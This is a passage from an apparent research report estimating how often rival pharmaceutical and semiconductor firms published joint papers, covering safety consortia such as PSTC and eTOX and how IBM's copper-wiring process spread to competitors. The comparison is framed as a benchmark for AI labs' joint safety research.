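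These limits assume that the database has no duplicate records. Duplicates would make the true ceiling higher. The count also omits some rival papers, because Rafols and colleagues credited acquired firms' papers to the eventual parent. But it includes papers by business partners, such as firms developing a drug together, and possibly some by people who changed employers. A joint venture could also raise the count if its papers were credited to both owners. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, for example, own ViiV Healthcare, which makes HIV drugs.

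Lim's thesis is a useful check. It covers a different list of drug firms and mostly earlier years, and its rate of 2.1 per cent is near the middle of the range.

Although this rate is low, the firms published together more often than chance would predict. Rafols and colleagues estimate that the 15 firms produced 5 per cent of the papers in their field in 1995 and 4 per cent in 2009. If the firms' names had been assigned to papers at random, a field of that size would have produced between 3,100 and 3,900 pairings of two firms on a paper. The surplus implies at least 5,115 pairings, which is at least 1.3 times the number expected by chance.

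That is surprisingly high for companies, whose researchers mostly write with their own colleagues. It is partly because the field is broad and includes a lot of medical research that drug firms take no part in. A few large projects with many firms could also explain many of the pairings.

The best available rate of joint publication between large drug firms is between 1 and 3 per cent of all their papers combined. The share for a single firm is higher because each joint paper counts towards at least two firms. On average across the 15 firms, weighted by how many papers each published, between 4 and 6 per cent of a firm's papers also had an author from one of the other 14.

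## How often did rival chip makers publish together, and at which stages of research?

Lim's count is still the most direct one for chip makers, and its rate of 1.3 per cent is lower than the 2.1 per cent for drug firms. On average, at least 2.6 per cent of a chip maker's articles had an author from another firm on the list, compared with at least 4.2 per cent of a drug firm's.

Much of the difference disappears when academic co-authorship is taken into account. Chip makers also wrote a smaller share of their articles with academics than drug firms did. They wrote roughly 25 articles with academics for every one with another listed firm, and drug firms wrote roughly 23. Chip makers may have written less with outsiders of any kind.

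Other data also suggest that chip makers cooperated with other companies far more often than they published with them. *Essays on Cooperation and/or Competition within R&D Communities* (Jiang, 2010) studied 68 established chip firms between 1989 and 2002. These firms wrote over 10,000 papers with university researchers and formed 631 "learning alliances" with other organisations. Even if 631 such alliances had produced all 1,032 of Lim's multi-firm articles, they would have averaged fewer than two articles each. This comparison is rough because the two samples cover different firms and years, and many alliance partners were not competitors.

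### Conference papers from 1995 to 2022

Lim counted journal articles, but chip engineers also present important results at conferences. *Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2023), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, covers 17,518 papers from the three leading chip conferences. Of these, 6,299 came from the International Electron Devices Meeting, 6,036 from the International Solid-State Circuits Conference and 5,183 from the VLSI Symposia.

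The share of papers by two or more institutions clearly rose from 1995 to about 2010 and has stayed roughly level since. Companies and academic institutions wrote 15 per cent of papers together in 2000, and that share rose until 2012 and then fell. The number of papers with a company author peaked in 2003, and since about 2010 academic institutions have contributed to more papers than companies have.

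None of these figures isolates papers between competing companies. Two universities that write together raise the first share as much as two chip makers do. The second share doesn't isolate rivals' papers either, because Interface counts research institutes as academic. The mixed group would include a paper by Intel, Samsung and a research institute, but not one by Intel and Samsung alone.

The growth in joint papers could therefore have come entirely from universities. The fall in company papers is some reason to expect fewer papers between rivals. The three conferences together have published a steady total of about 657 papers a year since 2004. If every company's output halved while that total stayed the same, the number of rival papers expected by chance would fall to a quarter, because it is proportional to the product of the two firms' outputs.

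It is less clear that companies became more secretive. Interface suggests that they are less eager to present their research than they were 20 years ago, but adds that the data do not show why. Part of the fall reflects the decline of Japan's chip industry, since companies wrote most of Japan's papers and published fewer as their business shrank. *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research*, a report by NCSES, the American government's science statistics agency, says that the number of semiconductor papers worldwide tripled in 20 years, to more than 100,000 in 2024. The conferences hardly grew, so academics may also have taken places that companies once filled.

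### Research institutes as meeting places

Some of the growth came from research and technology organisations, which are non-university institutes that do applied research with and for many firms. The largest in Europe is imec, in Leuven, Belgium. It had almost no papers at the three conferences in 1995 and 41 in 2022. In 2019 it contributed to 48 papers, while all the chip companies in the European Union together contributed to 26.

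An institute like imec could bring rivals together on a paper, as hospitals do for drug firms. Companies with a Belgian address wrote 120 of the conference papers with EU institutes, but only two of those papers came from companies headquartered in Belgium. The other 118 came from foreign companies whose researchers were working in Belgium, and Interface thinks they were probably there because of imec. If two competitors had staff on the same imec project, both companies' names could appear on a paper without a contract between them.

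However, this route cannot have produced many rival papers. EU institutes co-authored fewer than 5 per cent of the papers from American, South Korean and Taiwanese companies, so the share that also included a rival must be below 5 per cent too. This limit is an average over 28 years, and the share may have been higher after imec grew.

A company can also work closely with an institute without meeting any competitors there. French companies wrote 43 per cent of their papers with EU institutes, the highest share of any country with many papers. The main reason is that STMicroelectronics and the institute CEA-Leti both have laboratories in Grenoble.

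### Suppliers, users and the age of a technology

In *Unmasking the interplay between technology evolution and R&D collaboration*, Kapoor and McGrath (2014) studied more than 12,000 articles from industry conferences between 1990 and 2010, and distinguished suppliers, users (the chip makers) and research organisations. A paper by Intel and its competitor AMD would count as a collaboration between two users, the category closest to joint papers between rivals.

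The study follows deep ultraviolet lithography, the main way of printing circuits in those years. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths can print smaller features.

Kapoor and McGrath divide the technology's life into emergence, growth and maturity. They argue that companies face different problems at each stage, so both the balance between in-house and joint research and the mix of partners should change. Their abstract reports shifts among the three groups but gives no percentages.

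If they are right, a single industry-wide rate averages over technologies of different ages. In the early 2000s, chip makers were still extending deep ultraviolet machines while they worked on the next generation. Two companies could have had good reasons to publish together on the new technology while keeping their work on the old one secret.

### SEMATECH

American chip makers deserve their reputation as fierce competitors, according to the National Academies, but they set up several cooperative bodies in the 1980s. The best known is SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 of them formed in 1987 and 1988, when Japanese companies were taking their customers. A 1984 law had partly exempted registered research consortia from antitrust rules. Flamm and Wang write in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the Defense Department paid half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget. The consortium accepted only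 American companies and turned away Japan's NEC in 1988, although NEC had a factory in the United States.

Intel, Texas Instruments and AMD were mainly chip companies, but IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T also built computers or other systems that used chips, so not all the members were straightforward rivals.

SEMATECH's members first planned to make chips together. Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore describes what happened in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*. SEMATECH was to run two production lines, one using memory technology from IBM and the other using AT&T's. The plan went badly, partly because some members expected to receive the next generation of technology while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. They also found that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume.

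SEMATECH worked instead on the machines that all its members bought. Many American equipment makers were small firms with a single product, and SEMATECH helped them make their tools more reliable and taught them quality control. It also developed a method for calculating the full cost of owning a machine and compared manufacturing performance across the industry. Members could benefit from buying better machines without giving competitors their production methods.

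Members could also talk to each other more freely. According to Moore, fear of antitrust action had previously kept chip makers from discussing their work, except at certain conferences. At SEMATECH they found they were working on much the same problems, and they avoided some duplicate work and dead ends.

SEMATECH's members jointly paid for projects they thought would benefit the whole industry, but Flamm and Wang note that members also competed on their own projects and tried to keep those results from leaking. Some of the consortium's results did become public. John Horrigan, whose thesis Flamm and Wang review, found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that also built systems but had little effect on those of members that only made chips. There was some evidence that companies outside the consortium benefited too.

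Economists disagree about how SEMATECH's shared projects affected members' own research. Irwin and Klenow found that members spent slightly less on research relative to sales, though the effect was only marginally significant. They concluded that members had stopped paying separately for the same work. Flamm and Wang reply that sharing can also lead to more research. If two firms must each complete three preliminary projects before starting one of their own, splitting the cost of the preliminary work may make their own projects worth doing. Both sides treat SEMATECH as a place where competitors pooled some results.

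A count of joint papers may miss nearly all of that cooperation. Suppose Intel and AMD each lent an engineer to SEMATECH and the two engineers wrote a paper together. It would count as a joint paper between rivals if each engineer listed their employer, but not if both listed SEMATECH, because it would then look like the work of one organisation.

Later projects were even less likely to result in joint papers between chip makers. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes SEMATECH as mainly coordinating work and setting standards, with most of its projects carried out elsewhere. SEMATECH also led the industry's roadmap, a shared schedule of the technologies future chips would need and the problems that could delay them. Foreign companies joined its projects from 1995, and federal funding ended in 1996. A paper from one of these later projects might name an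 equipment supplier but none of the chip makers that had chosen and paid for the work.

Access also came to depend on the type of membership. In 2004 SEMATECH moved some of its manufacturing research into a separate organisation with more members. Companies that joined only the new organisation, such as TSMC and NEC, had no access to the most advanced research, including lithography. The nine full members, including AMD, IBM, Intel and Samsung, could use the results of both organisations, so several direct competitors were still sharing work on lithography, one of the industry's most valuable technologies.

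### An alliance with a publication record

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which succeeded deep ultraviolet lithography, shows more clearly what researchers published while rivals were cooperating. In March 1997, EUV LLC, a company led by Intel that included Motorola and AMD, signed a research agreement with three American government laboratories, according to Schacht and McLoughlin's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*.

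Micron, Infineon and IBM joined later, as did ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, reports that the partners committed $250 million to the laboratories and received the rights to the programme's inventions in return. Japan set up its own programme with ten chip makers and two equipment suppliers. A second Japanese group, formed in 2002, included Canon and Nikon, which competed directly in lithography machines.

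In a technical history of EUV, VerWey counted 1,035 publications on the technology. Only about 15 a year appeared from 1989 to 1993, and the vast majority date from 1997 onwards, when the consortia were forming or already at work. Many of the papers appeared a decade or more before the first electronic products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Most of the research was still applied, because its purpose was to build a machine that could work in a factory.

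The timing does not prove that cooperation between rivals produced the papers. Companies and governments were spending more on EUV at the same time, which would have led to more papers in any case. The number of papers had also reached a smaller peak around 1993, before Intel and its partners formed EUV LLC.

Research on masks, photoresists and optics was among the most steadily published. Few publications dealt with the light source, although it was the hardest part of the machine to get right. VerWey suggests that companies may have kept their work on the light source, and perhaps on measurement techniques, as trade secrets. If so, secrecy depended on who hoped to profit from each part of the machine as well as on how close that part was to the market.

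The list of publications cannot show how many came from two or more chip makers. EUV LLC paid government scientists to do much of the research, so a paper could list a laboratory but not the companies that funded the work. The list is also incomplete, since VerWey found an average of 248 EUV papers a year in the database Web of Science from 1997 to 2017, or about 5,200 in all. A technical history may favour milestones over routine work, and milestone papers could have different kinds of authors from routine ones.

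Some of the largest cooperation on EUV would not appear in author lists. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for further development at ASML in exchange for shares. Intel committed $4 billion and the other two $1 billion each.

### About 1 per cent, with a wide margin

Lim's figure of 1.3 per cent for 1985 to 1997 is best treated as an upper limit on the share of papers written jointly by strict rivals in the journals he covered, because his list includes suppliers such as Canon. If half of the multi-firm articles were between companies that did not compete, the rival rate would be about 0.7 per cent. Nobody has sorted those articles by whether the firms were rivals, so the true rate could be even lower.

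The range is wider for later years. Camerani and colleagues' study of large firms in all industries gives a rough upper limit. The 2,500 firms published 314,411 papers from 2011 to 2015. Counting each paper once for every firm on it, Camerani and colleagues recorded 342,152. The difference is 27,741, so at most 8.8 per cent of the papers had two or more of the firms on them. That share includes papers with suppliers, customers and companies in unrelated industries, so papers between rivals alone should be much rarer. Chip makers could be above the average, however, so 8.8 per cent is not a strict limit for them.

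Rival chip makers published together at a rate of about 1 per cent, which is the best working figure but rests mainly on journal articles from before 1998. The recent rate could be 2 or 3 per cent, given the growth of joint papers at chip conferences, but a rate below 1 per cent would fit the decline in company papers equally well.

The evidence on research stages is indirect, because it comes from the subjects on which chip makers cooperated. They worked together most successfully on equipment, materials and measurement, applied research that can be close to production. Rivals' joint papers probably covered the same subjects, and probably seldom described the processes each company used in its own factories.

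## Did rival drug firms write together more when the subject was safety?

Chip makers worked together most successfully on machines and materials that all of them needed. Drug firms share a similar interest in tests that show early whether a new medicine will harm patients. Papers on these tests are the closest match in either industry to AI safety papers, because they deal with hazards that every competitor faces. The overall rate of joint papers for large drug firms, 1 to 3 per cent, also counts papers on the firms' own products, which rivals have less reason to write together. If the rate for safety papers is higher, comparing AI labs with the overall figure would make the labs look more cooperative than they are.

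Sauer, Walker and Porter (2015), in *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, explain that the incentives differ because the profits from a new drug go to the firm that developed it, whereas every firm benefits from a better safety test. Sharing safety research still carries risks for a firm, since toxicity results can reveal which compounds it is developing or has dropped, and a more sensitive test may count against one of its own drugs.

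No available count separates rival drug firms' joint papers on safety from their other joint papers. The best evidence comes from two projects, one American and one European, in which competitors pooled their safety data.

### Kidney tests from competing laboratories

The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), an American non-profit launched in 2005, organised the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC) so that drug firms could share and check their safety tests. The consortium had 16 member firms in 2008, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. It had 17 in 2010, according to a press release from Nature Biotechnology, and 18 in 2015. According to the press release, organ damage eliminates at least a third of the compounds that enter drug development.

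*The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, an overview of the consortium's early work, gives two reasons for working together. Showing that a test is reliable takes data on many compounds, which a single company cannot easily pay for. Intellectual property in the tests is also spread across many companies.

The consortium's first major project was on kidney damage. Toxicologists usually look for it by measuring creatinine and urea nitrogen, waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. But creatinine rises slowly, even after severe injury. The consortium hoped that certain proteins in urine would be earlier biomarkers, or measurable signs, of the damage.

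Technology Networks reports that Merck and Novartis found and tested the kidney biomarkers, then shared their findings with the consortium's other members. Blank, De Felice and colleagues (2009) assessed the evidence for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity*. They write that the consortium considered 22 biomarkers and submitted seven, because many of the others had too little evidence.

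Researchers gave some rats substances known to damage kidneys and gave others substances that do not. They measured proteins in the rats' urine and examined the kidneys under a microscope, the most reliable way to see damage, to check how well each protein distinguished injured rats from healthy ones. Lowering the level that counts as a warning catches more injured animals but also causes more false alarms. The researchers plotted this trade-off for every possible warning level in a graph called a receiver operating characteristic curve, and some of the proteins did better than the two blood tests.

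Three sites contributed data, testing each biomarker with between five and 16 kidney-damaging substances, but only two substances were common to all three sites. According to the European Medicines Agency (2008), Novartis tested Han Wistar rats in groups of six, while Merck mostly tested Sprague Dawley rats in groups of four to six. The rivals were therefore largely combining separate studies, which requires less contact than running an experiment together.

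### What the regulators did, and the papers that followed

A firm that uses a new biomarker needs to know that regulators will accept the results. Regulators give that assurance through qualification, a formal decision that a biomarker is reliable for a stated purpose. Sauer and colleagues write that qualification takes considerably more proof than publication in a scientific journal.

The consortium sent the FDA and the European Medicines Agency its main submission and eight supplements between June and November 2007. Under the FDA's pilot procedure, a review team first decided whether a proposal deserved a full review, then met the applicants to look for gaps in the data before assessing the complete evidence. The two agencies also held joint videoconferences with the consortium.

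On 14 April 2008 the FDA sent a letter, *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (2008), to the kidney group's co-chairs, Frank Dieterle of Novartis and Frank Sistare of Merck, and to the consortium's director at C-Path. The European agency adopted its conclusions the same month and, after a public consultation, issued them in January 2009 as *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009).

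Blank and colleagues accepted all seven biomarkers for voluntary use in rat studies alongside the existing tests, but not as the main way to monitor kidneys in people. They also raised concerns about how well the laboratories had validated their measurements and whether the specialists who examined the kidneys knew which substance each rat had received.

The main group of papers appeared two years after the FDA's letter. In May 2010 the journal Nature Biotechnology carried ten publications on the project in one issue, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Critical Path Institute's Predictive Safety Testing Consortium Announces Special Issue*. One of them describes the submission to the regulators and has authors from 13 drug firms, including Merck, Novartis, Pfizer and AstraZeneca. Its authors also include officials from both agencies who had reviewed the submission. Another paper in the issue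 has authors from Merck, Novartis and a Harvard teaching hospital.

So at least two of the ten publications were joint papers between rivals. That share is far higher than drug firms' overall rate, but such papers are to be expected in a special issue about a consortium. It is weak evidence of how often firms write with competitors in the rest of their safety research, such as reports on the side effects of their own drugs.

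The paper with 13 drug firms includes 78 pairs of firms, but most pairs probably did no experiments together. The company data in the special issue came from Merck and Novartis, so employees of the other 11 firms probably helped more with assembling and judging the evidence than with the experiments.

The cooperation lasted well beyond the special issue. The consortium and a second partnership, run by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, later submitted kidney biomarkers to the FDA for use in clinical trials. The FDA announced its decision in a *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary*. C-Path's *BmDR Newsletter March 2026* (2026) highlights a recent paper on how drug developers use a panel of six of these urine tests in early trials.

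### Confidential reports in a shared database

European drug firms pooled a different kind of safety research. Firms keep most of their animal test reports private. Reports on compounds that never reached the market are especially hard to find, and some are in paper archives that even a firm's own scientists struggle to search.

In 2010, 13 drug firms began extracting data from these archives for a project called eTOX. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* describes two uses for the data. Toxicologists could estimate the risks of a new molecule by looking up similar ones, and programmers could train computer models to predict toxicity. By 2014 the firms had contributed more than 4,000 studies.

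Lhasa Limited, a charity, held the database as an "honest broker", a neutral party that every firm trusted with its data. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* describes the rules for access. Everyone in the project could see data that a firm had classed as non-confidential, but only Lhasa and the firm that owned the data could see confidential data. Anyone who wanted to build a model with confidential data first had to sign a secrecy agreement with the owner. The database also included public data, which people outside the project could use.

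A firm could therefore contribute a confidential report that no competitor ever read, though its rivals might still learn something from a model trained on it. The names on an eTOX paper would not show whether rivals had read the report or learned from the model.

The project's publications show little sign that sharing data led rivals to write together. Innovative Health Initiative's *Bibliometric Analysis of Ongoing Projects* (2023) lists 92 eTOX papers up to 2022. Forty came from a single institution, so they cannot be joint papers between rivals. That leaves at most 52 with authors from competing firms, and probably far fewer, because universities and specialist modelling groups could also write papers together.

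### Safety projects and other projects

The report that lists the eTOX papers covers the whole Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership between the European Union and the European drug industry. IMI funded 182 projects on subjects from arthritis to autism, so safety research could be compared with other work under the same programme if the report gave the number of papers with two or more companies. It instead counts papers that combine at least two sectors, classing organisations as academic, medical, corporate, government or other.

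The programme included at least six drug safety projects besides eTOX. *Challenges and Future of Drug-Induced Liver Injury Research* describes SAFE-T and TransBioLine as consortia that looked for biomarkers of organ damage. MIP-DILI studied liver damage caused by drugs, and TransQST studied how drugs disturb whole biological systems. eTRANSAFE succeeded eTOX, and PROTECT worked on ways to monitor the safety of medicines.

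| Project | Papers, 2010–2022 | With two or more institutions | With two or more sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-T | 21 | 20 (95%) | 20 (95%) |
| TransBioLine | 24 | 23 (96%) | 21 (88%) |
| MIP-DILI | 109 | 81 (74%) | 73 (67%) |
| eTOX | 92 | 52 (57%) | 28 (30%) |
| eTRANSAFE | 29 | 19 (66%) | 13 (45%) |
| TransQST | 59 | 51 (86%) | 36 (61%) |
| PROTECT | 99 | 97 (98%) | 95 (96%) |
| The seven safety projects together | 433 | 343 (79%) | 286 (66%) |
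| All IMI projects | about 8,900 | 86% | 67% |

The seven safety projects together had about the same share of cross-sector papers as IMI as a whole, and a somewhat smaller share of cross-institution papers. The cross-sector share ranged from 30 per cent for eTOX to 96 per cent for PROTECT, so the type of research seems to matter more than whether the subject is safety. A biomarker study needs patients, samples and laboratories from several places, whereas one group can build a computer model alone.

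Neither measure is a good substitute for a count of papers that rivals wrote together. A paper by a university and a hospital counts as cross-sector even though no company was involved, while a paper by Pfizer and Novartis alone does not. The Innovative Health Initiative reported in 2024 that 96 per cent of IMI's cross-sector papers included academic organisations and 72 per cent included health-care organisations. Safety projects that worked mainly with animals or computers needed hospitals less, which would lower their cross-sector share however often companies wrote together.

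A figure in the 2023 report gives a better upper limit on the share of papers with two or more rival companies. Papers that joined the public and private sectors made up 27.6 per cent of the cross-sector papers, or about 1,650 papers, which is 19 per cent of IMI's total. The share with rival companies is probably well below 19 per cent, because a paper needs only one company to be counted. The limit is not strict, since it leaves out papers written by companies alone.

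Other figures suggest that companies played a small part in IMI's publications. The ten pairs of institutions with the most joint publications included no companies. In London, King's College had 864 IMI publications and GlaxoSmithKline had 125.

Consortium papers are also too few to change the drug industry's overall rate much. The 2023 report found 574 papers from 2010 to 2022, or about 44 a year, that acknowledged C-Path, whose consortia cover many subjects besides safety. The 15 large firms that Rafols and colleagues studied published about 10,700 papers a year between 1995 and 2009. Even if rival firms had co-written every C-Path paper, those papers would have made up only 0.4 per cent of an output that size.

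Rival drug firms wrote some safety papers together, and a few of these involved far more firms than an ordinary joint paper. It is unknown whether they did so at a higher rate than in other research. Finding out would require a count of all the firms' safety papers, including those they wrote alone.

### Would the firms have written together anyway?

Regulators gave the PSTC firms a reason to agree in public. A safety test is more useful if the FDA accepts it from every firm rather than just one, and a submission from many firms is harder to dismiss as one company's attempt to make its drug look safe. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA, EMA to Consider Additional Drug Safety Test Results* (2008), the two agencies had in 2004 made preparations for joint reviews of biomarkers. The kidney project was the first in which a group of drug firms developed safety tests together and presented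 them jointly to both agencies.

The order of events fits the idea that regulators caused the joint papers. The agencies created the procedure, the firms used it, and the special issue came out after the agencies had decided. The paper with 13 firms could not have existed in that form without the regulators, because it is about their review and some of them helped write it.

Merck and Novartis might still have published their kidney research without the agencies, separately or together. They had done the experiments, and a better kidney test would have helped them choose between their own compounds. But some of what they knew might have stayed private. Blank and colleagues note that Merck had extensively studied one of the seven proteins, trefoil factor-3, but that the submission gave little other background on it.

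Rival drug firms needed a shared problem, as well as a regulator's attention, to cooperate. A firm could go to the regulator alone when a biomarker served its own product. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* examined 77 procedures from 2008 to 2020 in which applicants asked the European agency for advice or a decision on biomarkers. Companies started 36 of them, and 20 of those concerned a specific drug programme. Bristol-Myers Squibb, for example, obtained three favourable opinions on biomarkers for choosing patients for trials of its own Alzheimer's drug.

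Cooperation did not always need a formal route to approval either. *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)* describes a programme that examined how well laboratory and animal tests predict a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance. The institute published its results before regulators and industry used them in an international guideline. But the programme was a response to public health reports about drugs already in use, and firms could reasonably expect regulators to act on the problem.

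The effect of public money is harder to judge. An FDA grant and membership fees funded PSTC, and the firms contributed their own work. In one recent funding statement, C-Path reported that the American government provided 56 per cent of its funding, or $23.7 million. The European Union paid half of IMI's budget, but the large companies received none of that money. They supplied the other half, mostly as staff time and access to facilities. Public money therefore paid the companies' partners and lowered the cost of working together, but the companies still had to think the research was worth their scientists' time.

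Critics have questioned whether IMI needed to subsidise research that large firms already wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *More private than public* (2020) asked what the partnership added and whether its priorities met public health needs such as HIV and neglected tropical diseases. If the firms would have done the same research anyway, the subsidy may mainly have changed who worked together, and so who shared authorship of the papers.

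Some evidence suggests that drug firms will share safety data without a programme like IMI. *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* explains that the eTOX partners chose Lhasa partly because it had already helped firms share data on manufacturing impurities and on the inactive ingredients in medicines. No firm's advantage depends much on either. But sharing data may not lead to joint papers, since the firms in eTOX shared a great deal of data and produced few papers that could be joint work between rivals.

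Without regulators or public money, drug firms would probably still have written occasional safety papers with one or two competitors. A paper by 13 firms would have been much less likely, because the firms would have had no joint submission to describe and less reason to show that they agreed.

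## Did know-how pass between chip makers through joint papers?

The paper on kidney tests that 13 drug firms signed shows that they agreed on some results, but not whether any of them learned something useful from the others. We can examine that question more closely with chip makers, because Lim traced how copper wiring, a valuable technique, got from the company that developed it to its competitors in the 1990s.

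### Wiring chips with copper

Thin metal lines called interconnects carry electricity between the transistors on a chip. For about 30 years chip makers used aluminium for these lines, although copper has 40 per cent less resistance and so makes chips faster and cooler. With aluminium, engineers covered the chip in metal and used a reactive gas to eat away the unwanted parts. Copper is very hard to remove this way, and it seeps into silicon and contaminates the transistors. IBM solved both problems by reversing the order of the steps. In its "damascene" process, engineers first cut grooves into an insulating layer and line them with a barrier that holds the copper in. They then put the chip in a chemical bath and run a current through it to fill the grooves with copper, which is called electroplating. Finally, they polish the surface flat.

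Many engineers at first thought it absurd to dip a delicate silicon wafer into a dirty plating bath, so a dozen companies are unlikely to have thought of the same process independently.

Lim chose copper because it required new skills, which made it possible to identify the earlier research that should have helped a firm adopt it. Lim found 216 relevant American patents from 1976 to 1999 and 413 relevant journal articles from 1985 to 1997, and counted the patents' citations to earlier patents and articles. Citations are an imperfect record of who learned from whom, partly because patent examiners add some of them, so Lim also interviewed about two dozen scientists, managers and academics who had worked on copper.

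### Fast adopters that had published nothing

IBM started its copper research in the 1960s, announced the result in September 1997 and shipped its first copper chips a year later. The table compares IBM with ten other chip makers. Lim finished the thesis in August 2000, so the dates marked "expected" are forecasts from interviews and news reports.

| Company | Copper papers, 1985–1997 | Research began | First copper chips shipped |
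|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 40 | 1960s | September 1998 |
| NTT | 8 | about 1990 | 2000 or later (expected) |
| AT&T (later Lucent) | 7 | 1993 | 2001 (expected) |
| Hitachi | 5 | about 1986 | end of 2000 (expected) |
| Motorola | 3 | 1990 | mid-1999 |
| Intel | 3 | 1988 | 2002 (expected) |
| Texas Instruments | 2 | mid-1990s | 2001 (expected) |
| AMD | 1 | 1995 | June 2000 |
| VLSI Technology | 0 | 1997 | end of 1999 |
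| TSMC | 0 | mid-1998 | end of 1999 |
| UMC | 0 | mid-1998 | end of 1999 |

TSMC and UMC, two Taiwanese companies that make chips to other firms' designs, had published nothing on copper and took about 18 months to start shipping. NTT had published more than any company except IBM and was still not shipping after about ten years. Leaving IBM out, firms that published more on copper did not patent more on it either, as the correlation between papers and patents was −0.09, which is practically zero. This estimate is rough because it covers few firms, none with more than eight papers.

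The other firms clearly depended on IBM. All the copper processes on the market used its damascene method with electroplating. Copper patents cited IBM patents 265 times, more than three times as often as any other company's, though 103 of those citations came from IBM's own patents. Excluding self-citations by all companies, IBM received 162 of 1,004 citations, and Texas Instruments came next with 65. These numbers probably understate IBM's influence, because it relied on secrecy and patented little of its copper work until the mid-1990s.

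The Taiwanese firms' speed is less impressive than it looks. Their first chips had copper only in the top two layers of wiring, while IBM and Motorola used it in six. The Taiwanese firms also started after IBM had shown that copper worked, when equipment makers were beginning to sell the necessary machines, so almost any firm that started in 1998 would have needed less time than one that started in 1988.

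Some of the slower firms may also have been less interested in copper. Intel said it could get the same performance from aluminium with a better insulator. Lim doubts that this fully explains the delay, but accepts that the case cannot show whether a firm's own research or its outside contacts helped it more. Even so, companies that had done none of the early research must have learned the technique from others.

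### Students, former employees and a million-dollar contract

Before IBM's announcement, much of the know-how passed through universities. Around 1988 SEMATECH made copper a priority and began funding work at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Cornell and the State University of New York. Researchers there told Lim that they were largely rediscovering what IBM already knew, but doing so in public. Between 1985 and 1997, universities and government laboratories published 203 papers on copper wiring, while companies published 109.

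The students who had done the research seem to have mattered more than the papers. Companies competed to hire graduates who already knew how to plate or polish copper. SEMATECH's members had an advantage because they could judge the students at annual reviews of the research it funded, before other employers met them. At conferences, companies would discuss the general direction of research but not how their own processes worked.

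IBM's papers could even lead readers to a method the company had abandoned. By about 1983, IBM researchers had promising results from depositing copper as a vapour. Around 1989, IBM discovered that electroplating worked far better and switched to it almost at once. Its researchers published the vapour results only in 1990, and university researchers then spent much of the early 1990s on that method.

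Competitors still read IBM's papers. IBM was the largest single source of the scientific articles cited in copper patents from Motorola, AMD and Applied Materials, the biggest maker of chip-making equipment. Papers therefore did carry knowledge between these companies, but competitors could learn from them without being co-authors.

SEMATECH also ran its own copper programme in Austin, Texas, which grew from about 1993. Its most useful contribution was testing equipment from different makers, since until then firms had only anecdotes about how well the machines worked. Nearly all the members sent employees to Austin for two years at a time. Most of the results went only to members, and SEMATECH itself published only two papers on copper.

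In 1994 or 1995 SEMATECH paid IBM $1 million for samples and data on how well its copper conducted. IBM did not say how it had deposited the copper, but the measurements helped SEMATECH choose electroplating over the alternatives. NTT and Hitachi had no such access, because SEMATECH did not admit foreign members until 1999. Lim thinks this helps explain why they were slow despite their early research.

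Other know-how left IBM with its employees. During a financial crisis in the early 1990s, IBM made deep cuts to the copper project and nearly closed it. Several important researchers went to competitors and equipment makers, including at least one who joined Motorola. The new employers said they held these people to their secrecy agreements with IBM, but the companies probably still benefited indirectly, because someone who knows which methods failed can save a new employer a lot of time without revealing a recipe.

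Author lists are a poor record of these moves. In copper papers, only two authors changed their address from IBM to another company, but some of the people who left became managers and stopped publishing. The lists can also miss much of a career like that of C. Ting, who had worked at IBM and co-wrote an influential Intel paper in 1989 on plating copper without an electric current. Ting was later an inventor on three patents that Cornell, SEMATECH and Intel owned together, then worked at AMD, and then founded a company that made copper equipment.

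Motorola used nearly all of these channels. It recruited from IBM and from the universities that SEMATECH funded, and its employees ran SEMATECH's wiring programme for two consecutive terms. It was also designing the PowerPC microprocessor with IBM. They did not exchange manufacturing methods, but they had to share design rules, the specifications for laying out a chip. Motorola could tell from these rules that IBM was planning to use copper. It had published three papers on copper by the time it shipped its own copper chips, less than a year after IBM.

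### Machines and licences

After IBM announced its copper process in September 1997, Motorola and Texas Instruments announced their own within weeks, and firms that were further behind looked for a partner that already had the technology. Lim found no copper alliances between chip makers before 1998, but lists nine agreements from July 1998 to January 2000.

The most important agreement was between AMD and Motorola, which both made microprocessors. In July 1998 Motorola licensed its copper process to AMD in return for AMD's technology for flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, and neither company paid the other. The agreement was for seven years, and each company placed employees in the other's design laboratories. AMD used Motorola's process in a new factory in Dresden, which was producing sample chips by the end of 1999. Most joint papers could not represent such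 a close exchange between competitors.

TSMC and UMC learned mainly from equipment makers. In 1995 IBM secretly began developing a machine for depositing copper with a small supplier called Novellus. The contract at first barred Novellus from selling the machine to certain companies, including Intel. To mislead competitors, the partners put the project in Portland, Oregon, near Intel's development site. Once the restrictions ended, Novellus could sell to IBM's rivals, and UMC was one of its first customers. TSMC worked closely with another equipment maker, Applied Materials.

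Suppliers passed on their knowledge of how to use the machines along with the machines themselves. Neither Taiwanese company's team had much experience with copper, and both teams mainly worked on fitting the suppliers' knowledge into their own factories. No single machine was enough to make copper wiring, so some suppliers formed alliances to sell a complete set. In *The many faces of absorptive capacity* (2009), the published version of the copper study, Lim argues that firms typically first learn a new technology by hiring people and working with universities and consortia. As the technology matures, they rely more on suppliers, who by then have built much of the knowledge into their products.

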